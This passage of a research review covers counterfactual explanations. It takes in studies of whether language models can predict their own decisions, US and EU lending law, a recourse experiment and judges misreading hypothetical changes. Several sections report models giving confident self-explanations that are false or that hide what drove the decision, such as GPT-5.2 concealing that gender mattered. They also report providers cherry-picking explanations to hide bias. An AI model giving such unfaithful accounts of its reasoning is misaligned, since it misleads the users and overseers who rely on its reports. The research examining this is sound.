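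Mayne and colleagues link this to training. Models first learn to predict text about the world, and later training rewards good answers. Neither stage rewards a model for predicting what it would say in a separate conversation. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not train any models to test it.

Telling DeepSeek-R1 to predict its own answers made little difference. The researchers gave it a six-step plan that required it to consider at least five candidate counterfactuals and predict its answer to each. The share of valid counterfactuals rose only from 21% to 23%. The model now made these predictions, but they were often wrong.

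### Evidence that self-explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a later paper with two of the same researchers. They studied whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its next one. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

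Each model made a decision and explained it in ordinary prose. Five other language models, the predictors, then guessed what it would decide in a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. In most of the datasets, the second case was a real one that differed from the first in at most two features. The study used 7,000 such pairs. It measured the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed:

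gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, which is 9.55 of the 27.5 points it could have gained, or about 35%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 36.5%.

All five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading between about 6% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model. This figure includes cases that they would have got wrong without the explanations, so it may overstate the harm. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, though nothing in its first explanation would have told a reader that gender mattered.

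### How both results can hold

The two studies require different degrees of precision. Suppose a language model that decides like model A gives the explanation that the applicant's debt is too high for their income. A reader could then predict that someone with the same income and much less debt has a better chance, but not whether a debt of 7 would be low enough. A statement of the smallest change has to identify exactly where the model's decision switches, and a slight error makes it false. The second case in the later study could be far from that boundary, where a rough understanding of how the model decides is enough.

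Most of the gain in the later study also did not depend on a model's knowledge of itself. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. In all five families, the substitute explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit or more. The rest may come from self-knowledge, as the paper argues, but much of the help came from a sensible account of why someone might make the decision, which a model can give without knowing its own decision boundary.

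The explanations also corrected a bias in the predictors, which overpredicted how often the decision would change between the two cases. People may not share this bias and may use explanations less effectively than a language model does.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a much smaller benefit for people. Their 28 volunteers guessed GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no variations on an earlier question. Reading GPT-4's explanation of its earlier answer raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 guesses in each condition, the accuracy gain could easily be due to chance. Language models acting as judges improved by 15 to 31 percentage points on average, but the comparison is not exact because they also saw explanations from other models.

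Hong and Roth also describe people who switched from a correct guess to a wrong one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail in an explanation. The explanations were prose, not counterfactuals. No published experiment appears to have tested what lay users come to believe after reading a language model's counterfactuals about itself.

### Tests on newer models

Newer models have replaced all seven models in the 2025 study. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of its complete-table test on models released in 2026, so we don't know whether these newer models find their boundaries more reliably.

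Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They asked models whether a given edit to a question would change their answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered a maths problem with 623. After the researchers inserted a misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Yet when shown both versions, each model predicted that its answer would stay the same. The researchers chose this example to illustrate failure. Overall, they found that current models have some, but limited, ability to predict their own behaviour. In another task, they asked a model to write an edit that would change its own answer, and scored it on whether the edit worked, regardless of whether a smaller edit would also have worked.

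Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two models on the measured effects of edits to their prompts. Both became much better at predicting the effects of new edits, which supports the idea that ordinary training gives models too little practice at such predictions. Training on prose explanations worked less well. The resulting explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they included confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

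Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign that models have special access to their own workings. After the same training on data about one model, a second model predicted the first as well as the first predicted itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in contrast, found a small advantage for self-explanations. But Karvonen and colleagues tested only two small models on yes-or-no predictions, so their result does not rule out an advantage for larger models writing in prose.

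Language models may produce counterfactuals more easily for text than for numbers. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten older models to edit film reviews and short passages as little as possible while changing the models' own classifications of them. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the edited texts mostly stayed close to the originals. The researchers could not determine the smallest possible edit because there are too many possible texts to try.

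The improvement with size contrasts with the 2025 study, which found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance. The task may explain the difference. A small edit to a film review, such as replacing "terrible" with "great", can reverse the verdict, but with house sizes the model has to identify the threshold.

### Realistic changes that change nothing

Language models often propose ordinary-looking cases without being asked to. To make an 8,000-square-foot house cheaper, DeepSeek-R1 rejected 500 square feet as perhaps too extreme and chose 2,000 as more reasonable. When revising a person's details to predict a higher income, Llama 3.3 often described someone aged 30 to 50 with a bachelor's degree. There are exceptions, such as o3, which tended to choose the largest possible house, though someone could still own a house that size.

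Mayne and colleagues did not measure how realistic the models' counterfactuals were. They gave the models a list of permitted values, which ruled out an age of 140, but the income table included combinations such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. Their results therefore cannot show how often the models would have suggested impossible cases without that list.

A realistic counterfactual can still misrepresent how a model decides. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions from a US medical licensing dataset. After each answer, the model had to make the smallest realistic change to the patient's case that would make a specified alternative answer correct. In one case, GPT-4o mini changed a 24-year-old man with inflamed sections of bowel to a woman. An automated judge gave this change full marks for plausibility, but the model gave the same answer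 to the revised question. A patient who had read only the proposed change would have concluded that the model's answer depended on sex.

Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) passed the test. An attempt could also fail because the change was too large or implausible, or because the reply had the wrong format, so this figure is not directly comparable with those for incomes and house prices. Language models alone judged plausibility, and no clinicians checked their judgments. The most accurate model, MedGemma 27B, answered 87.1% of the questions correctly but produced a valid counterfactual for only 63.3% of them.

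Prompts designed to produce better explanations can make them less accurate. Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to identify the main reasons for their classification before editing the text. The edits became smaller and agreed better with the evidence people had marked as important, but they were less likely to change the model's classification. Readers would probably have found these counterfactuals more convincing, even though more of them were false.

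Search algorithms test whether a change alters the decision, but they may return an impossible case. Keeping counterfactuals close to real data addresses that weakness. A language model's counterfactual is more likely to look sensible but fail to change the decision. Before showing a counterfactual to anyone, the provider could run the model on the changed input in a separate conversation, several times if its answers vary. This would catch most false statements but not changes that are larger than necessary, like o3's mansion. To catch those, the provider would also have to test closer inputs, as a search algorithm does.

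## Counterfactual reasons in lending, courts and law

In most of the experiments, researchers chose the counterfactuals and participants had little to lose. When a lender rejects a real application, it decides which changes to mention, and the applicant may spend months making them. The law limits what the lender can leave out.

### When true advice fails

Barocas and colleagues use the term "feature-highlighting explanations" for both counterfactuals and the reasons that US lenders must give rejected applicants, because both name a few features and withhold the rest. They argue that such explanations help people only if four assumptions hold, and that lenders rarely check them. They use hypothetical cases to show how true advice can go wrong, but don't measure how often it does.

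One assumption is that changing a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a second lender adds an applicant's income, in thousands, to five times their years in their current job, and approves totals of at least 60. It tells a rejected applicant, "With an income of 50 you would have been approved."

| Situation | Income | Years in job | Total | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
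| Today | 40 | 2 | 50 | refuse |
| The counterfactual | 50 | 2 | 60 | approve |
| Takes a new job that pays 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | refuse |
| Stays a year and gets a small raise | 45 | 3 | 60 | approve |

The lender still refuses the applicant who changes jobs to earn exactly the stated income, because the move resets their length of employment. The applicant may not have known that this counted. Requiring the counterfactual to be realistic would not help, because plenty of people earn 50 after two years in a job. This applicant can't reach that combination of income and length of employment by changing employer.

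Choosing the nearest counterfactual also assumes that the lender can use its data to compare changes in different features. The distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend reflects how much a feature varies across applicants, not how hard it is for one person to change. Under model A, an applicant with 5,000 in savings could reduce a debt of 10 to 5 tomorrow, while another would need years. If the lender has the same figures for both, it will give them the same advice. Barocas and colleagues suggest measuring changes by the money, effort or time they require, but point out that these requirements vary between people and that applicants may struggle to state all their constraints.

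The advice may also conflict with a person's other interests. The second lender could truthfully say that four years in the current job would have been enough, but an applicant offered a job with better health insurance would be unwise to turn it down for that reason. Conversely, a raise improves much more than a person's access to credit, so it may be worth pursuing even if reducing a debt would win approval sooner.

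The last assumption is that the model is stable, responds consistently to each feature and has only two possible outcomes. Lenders routinely retrain their models, so advice can be out of date before anyone has followed it. Wachter and colleagues therefore argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour even if the model has changed. That would protect an applicant who reached an income of 50 with everything else unchanged, but it is less clear what the lender would owe someone whose debt had meanwhile risen from 10 to 11.

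A model that responds inconsistently creates problems for people who fall short of the recommended changes, as well as for those who overshoot them. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model in which more debt counts against people with low incomes but in favour of people with higher incomes. Someone moving gradually towards the recommended figures could be worse off at some points along the way.

Real lenders also set interest rates, so applicants can be approved on different terms. Suppose model A's lender charges 12% interest to people who score between 30 and 49, and 6% to those who score 50 or more. "Income 50" leads to a score of 30 and a loan at 12%. An income of 60 with a debt of 5 would qualify for the 6% rate, but an applicant who would accept only that rate doesn't learn this from the explanation, and may conclude that 12% is the best rate available.

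### The lender's choice among true explanations

Someone has to choose which loan the explanation tells applicants how to get. The lender could let applicants name a target rate, pick the rate it considers best for them, or pick the rate that earns the lender the most. In each case the applicant could receive a true and valid counterfactual. Barocas and colleagues identify similar discretion in how the lender estimates how hard a change is and accounts for links between features. Applicants who receive an automatically generated explanation may not realise that anyone made these choices.

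A well-meaning lender would need to know a lot about applicants, including their health, family obligations and career plans, to choose well which change to present to them. People give such information to lawyers, but lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests and lenders generally do not. Barocas and colleagues propose exploring a similar duty for companies that explain automated decisions. At a minimum, they want the law to require companies to disclose how they generate explanations. The most useful part of that disclosure for a lay reader might be a plain statement that the lender chose one change from many.

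Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, compare selectively choosing counterfactuals to "p-hacking", in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A company that can generate thousands of counterfactuals for one decision can look for one that hides a bias, or give different people conflicting explanations. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh recommend that developers register their methods and assumptions in advance and keep to them, so that auditors can check for motivated choices. Research has also shown that a dishonest provider can steer the counterfactuals people receive.

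### What US lenders must tell rejected applicants

US credit law requires lenders to give reasons for rejecting an applicant, but not counterfactuals. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an anti-discrimination law, and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to send rejected applicants an "adverse action notice" with the specific reasons for the decision. The Fair Credit Reporting Act has a similar requirement for decisions based on credit data. In practice, lenders list up to four reasons. Regulation B's sample form includes "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

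Regulation B, as Barocas and colleagues quote it, requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons for a decision and forbids them to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Its official interpretation weakens this requirement considerably by letting lenders omit how or why a factor counted against the applicant. They may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If the model counts both short and long periods against applicants, the applicant can't tell which was the problem.

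The interpretation also describes two ways to find the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed, or with the average among all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. Suppose model A's lender gives one point for each thousand of income and subtracts two for each thousand of debt. Our applicant, with an income of 40 thousand and a debt of 10 thousand, gets 40 points for income and −20 for debt.

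| Comparison group | Average points for income | Average points for debt | Applicant's shortfall | Principal reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who only just passed | 55 | −24 | 15 on income, none on debt | Income |
| All applicants | 45 | −12 | 5 on income, 8 on debt | Debt |

The same applicant, refused by the same model, could therefore receive either reason, and acting on either one would not guarantee approval. If the notice listed debt and the applicant reduced it to the average of 6, the score would be 28 and the lender would refuse again. A counterfactual would describe a change that was enough for approval, but it might omit a serious weakness in the application that was hard to change, which a notice of principal reasons is supposed to reveal. Barocas and colleagues add that it is unclear whether lenders use either method.

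In May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, withdrew two circulars on these notices, one about credit decisions based on complex algorithms and the other about the proper use of its sample forms, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final because the CFPB is still reviewing its guidance.

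Lenders still have to give specific reasons, because withdrawing guidance does not repeal a statute or a regulation. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three main changes, none of them to the notices. One change affects what applicants can do with the reasons they receive, because the regulation no longer recognises "disparate impact", the principle that a neutral-looking policy can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group.

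### The EU ruling on credit scores

European data protection law comes closer to requiring an explanation of how the system works. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

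The case began when a mobile phone company, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it provided, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal. Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more.

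The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The judges added that, for profiling of this kind, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

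That sentence is the strongest official support for counterfactual explanations, but a national court could accept one under it without every court having to. It also refers to the extent to which a variation in the data would have mattered, and explaining that may require more than a single changed input. In the preceding paragraph, the CJEU says that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. An applicant who reads only "income 50" can't tell that the lender also used debt, so a lender that offered only one counterfactual might fall short.

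The judgment also weakens one commercial reason for keeping explanations short. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An independent body can therefore check whether a brief explanation matches the real system, even if the applicant never sees the details.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives a separate right to explanation to people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including many that assess creditworthiness. They can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article does not mention counterfactuals, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. The GDPR ruling therefore remains the closest guide to whether a counterfactual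 is enough.

These legal texts establish what people can demand, but contain no evidence of what recipients believe after reading an explanation. To find out how often notices or counterfactuals mislead applicants, researchers would have to survey people who had received them and compare their answers with how the lender's model decides.

### Using a counterfactual to try again

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing what people do with such explanations. Online participants acted as career counsellors for students whom an employer had rejected for an internship. Each student's résumé showed zero to five stars in each of four skills. Participants chose up to four courses, each worth one extra star, from a timetable covering three semesters.

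The students were struggling to pay rent and risked eviction, so participants had to get them accepted as soon as possible. Participants earned 10 cents for a successful plan that took one semester, 5 cents for two, 1 cent for three, and nothing for a plan that failed. The employer's model, a logistic regression, used the star ratings but not the rent or the timetable. In each case, seven combinations of courses would have led the model to accept the student.

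A counterfactual showed the star ratings of the nearest successful résumé. "Reason codes" listed the three most important skills in order, without numbers. The student could complete the counterfactual's courses in two semesters under a compatible timetable but needed three under a conflicting one, where another successful combination took only two.

Every participant saw both kinds of explanation. In the second experiment, a bar chart of each skill's importance replaced the counterfactual, and in the third, participants saw two counterfactuals instead of one. After exclusions, the experiments had 100, 100 and 102 participants.

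| Experiment | Explanation | Successful plans | Average semesters, compatible timetable | Average semesters, conflicting timetable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1 | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2 | Importance chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2 | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3 | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

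In the first experiment, counterfactuals did not significantly raise the success rate (p = .57), even though following one exactly was certain to work. When the timetable conflicted with the advice, counterfactuals led to much slower plans (p < .0001). Successful plans took either two or three semesters, so the average of 2.90 with counterfactuals means that roughly nine in ten took three, compared with about half with reason codes. When the timetable was compatible with the advice, counterfactuals led to slightly faster plans (p = .0002).

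Showing two counterfactuals significantly raised the success rate, which supports Wachter and colleagues' advice to offer several. It also helped under a third kind of timetable, where the student could complete one of the two suggestions in two semesters. Plans then averaged 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 for reason codes. But when neither suggestion suited the timetable, participants still tended to follow one of them.

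Participants' comments suggest that some held false beliefs. One person who had seen two counterfactuals wrote that the student would risk eviction "no matter what", although a faster plan existed. Few other studies have tested for this belief that no other change would work. A few participants also took a larger increase in a skill to mean that the skill mattered more to the employer.

However, most of the slow plans need not reflect a false belief. A participant could suspect that other routes existed and still prefer the one that was certain to work. Considering only the bonus, a two-semester plan was worth trying if its chance of success was above one in five, but someone advising a student might reasonably value certainty more. The researchers did not ask participants whether they thought the counterfactual was the only option.

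The results also do not show that US credit notices work better than counterfactuals. The study's reason codes ranked skills by their true weights in a simple model, whereas a lender may choose its reasons by comparing the applicant with an average. Upadhyay and colleagues point out that their participants were not themselves facing rejection. They present the slow plans as proof that counterfactuals can fail when the model lacks relevant information, not as an estimate of how often they do. Unrealistic advice did not cause the failures, because the dataset included every possible résumé, so every counterfactual counted as realistic.

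Participants' preferences did not match their results. In the first experiment, 74% preferred counterfactuals to reason codes, often because the exact numbers made choosing courses easier. Some who preferred reason codes said counterfactuals were misleading because they showed only one example of success.

### Judges who took the hypothetical as fact

Counterfactuals can also mislead people who use a model's advice to decide about someone else. For *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues interviewed eight US state judges about the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The judges averaged 16.4 years on the bench and already used the tool, which did not normally give them counterfactuals.

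The tool uses a defendant's age, current charge and seven facts about their criminal history. It assigns points to these and produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a new arrest and one for the risk of missing a court date. It also flags a high risk of violence. A local table converts these results into a recommendation, ranging from simple release to much stricter conditions. The researchers' counterfactuals were exact because the tool has so few inputs that they could check every possible change.

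The judges thought aloud while deciding invented cases based on real ones. After each decision, they saw which single changes to the defendant's record would have made the tool's recommendation stricter or more lenient, and could revise their decision. The researchers hoped the judges would use this to assess how sensitive the tool was to such changes. For example, if one missed court date changed the recommendation, a judge might ask why the defendant had missed it.

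All eight judges at first took the hypothetical changes as new facts. One judge, looking at a defendant who had missed two court dates, thought the number had fallen to one. Others wanted to know what the new pending charge was, though there was none. Several could not understand how the same defendant's record could have changed in both directions. They had formed false beliefs about the defendant, which is a more basic error than misjudging how the tool weighs its inputs. In a real case, a judge who made this mistake could detain someone over a conviction that never happened.

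Once the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored them, saying their task was to decide about the actual defendant. This is sensible when considering the facts of the case, but it overlooks what the counterfactuals show about the tool. One judge did say that a large jump caused by a single factor would raise questions about the underlying calculation. Another felt even more convinced that the original decision was right after realising that nothing had changed, although the counterfactual gave no reason to think so.

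The researchers gave the second group of four judges a live presentation with examples of how to use the counterfactuals. Nearly all could then correctly explain what a counterfactual was, but they made the same mistakes when they reached the cases. Yacoby and colleagues suspect legal training is partly responsible. Judges often ask whether an injury would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, but do not normally imagine the defendant with a different past.

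The display may also have added to the confusion. The judges saw the hypothetical changes in boxes next to a question about whether they wanted to change their decision, which could easily suggest that something about the case had changed. A sentence beginning "if the defendant had" might have been clearer.

The agreement among the eight judges gives only a rough idea of how common the mistake is. Even in a random sample, eight out of eight would be compatible with a true rate as low as 63%. The researchers instead recruited the judges directly and through personal referrals, in two states, and used only one version of the display. Interviews like these can reveal an unexpected mistake, but a larger study would have to measure how often it occurs.

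### Whether advice is enough

These studies are relevant to a dispute about what counterfactuals are for. Wachter and colleagues hoped counterfactuals could help people understand, contest and reverse decisions without revealing how the algorithm works. Our applicant, for example, can use "income 50" without knowing how the lender weighs debt. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that these three purposes can conflict and that understanding should come first.

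They describe the opposing position as "recourse-first" and quote Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano, who defended it in 2020 by arguing that recourse gives people the power to reverse harmful decisions in a wide range of circumstances. People make plans that depend on one another, such as moving house and changing jobs, and need to know which plans will succeed. A list of the factors that counted against them in the model may not help with that.

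Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reply with the example of a bank that refuses a 65-year-old a loan mainly because of age. The bank could truthfully say that the applicant would have succeeded if they had been five to ten years younger, or that they would have succeeded with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. Only the second explanation gives the applicant something to act on, but it conceals the main reason and presents the refusal as the applicant's problem to fix. Someone who knew that age played a role might question whether the bank's policy was lawful.

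The philosophers compare this to a landlord who breaks fire regulations and then tells tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had not kept books along the walls. A defender of recourse could answer that the 65-year-old still needs a loan, and that a legal challenge may take years. The bank could disclose the role of age as well.

Defenders can also argue that every valid counterfactual provides some understanding, because it answers a "what if" question about the model. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept this but consider the understanding almost trivial unless it concerns the core reasons for the decision. Those reasons are difficult to identify, and their example avoids the problem by assuming that age had the most weight and that the age counterfactual was also the nearest. In other cases, as with model A, the nearest counterfactual can change a feature other than the one with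 the most weight. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh offer no method for finding the core reasons, and concede that counterfactuals may turn out to be the wrong tool.

The dispute also affects whether lenders should remove unrealistic counterfactuals. Nobody can follow the advice to "be ten years younger", but it can show what a model relies on. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh therefore accept impossible changes when the model allows for them.

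The internship experiment suggests that the two aims are less opposed than either side implies. Participants learned something from reason codes about how the employer decided, which helped them act when the ready-made advice did not suit the student. When the advice did suit the student, a counterfactual worked as well or slightly better. The CJEU likewise treats understanding as a means of contesting a decision, since people cannot do so effectively without knowing the reasons for it.

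People's preference for counterfactuals does not clearly favour the recourse-first view, because Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would also let people have such advice. They think companies should always give the core reasons too, and should call the advice a "recommendation" instead of an explanation. No published experiment appears to have tested whether that label would prevent false beliefs. In Tešić and Hahn's salary experiment, a short note about what the explanations did not show reduced unsupported recommendations, which gives some reason to hope the label would help.

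For our applicant, a letter that served both purposes could be brief: "We subtract twice your debt from your income, and you were 10 short. One way to qualify would be an income of 50." But the lender would be disclosing its entire rule, which many firms would refuse to do. If the model used hundreds of features, the lender could not fit the rule into a letter and would again have to choose which parts to leave out.
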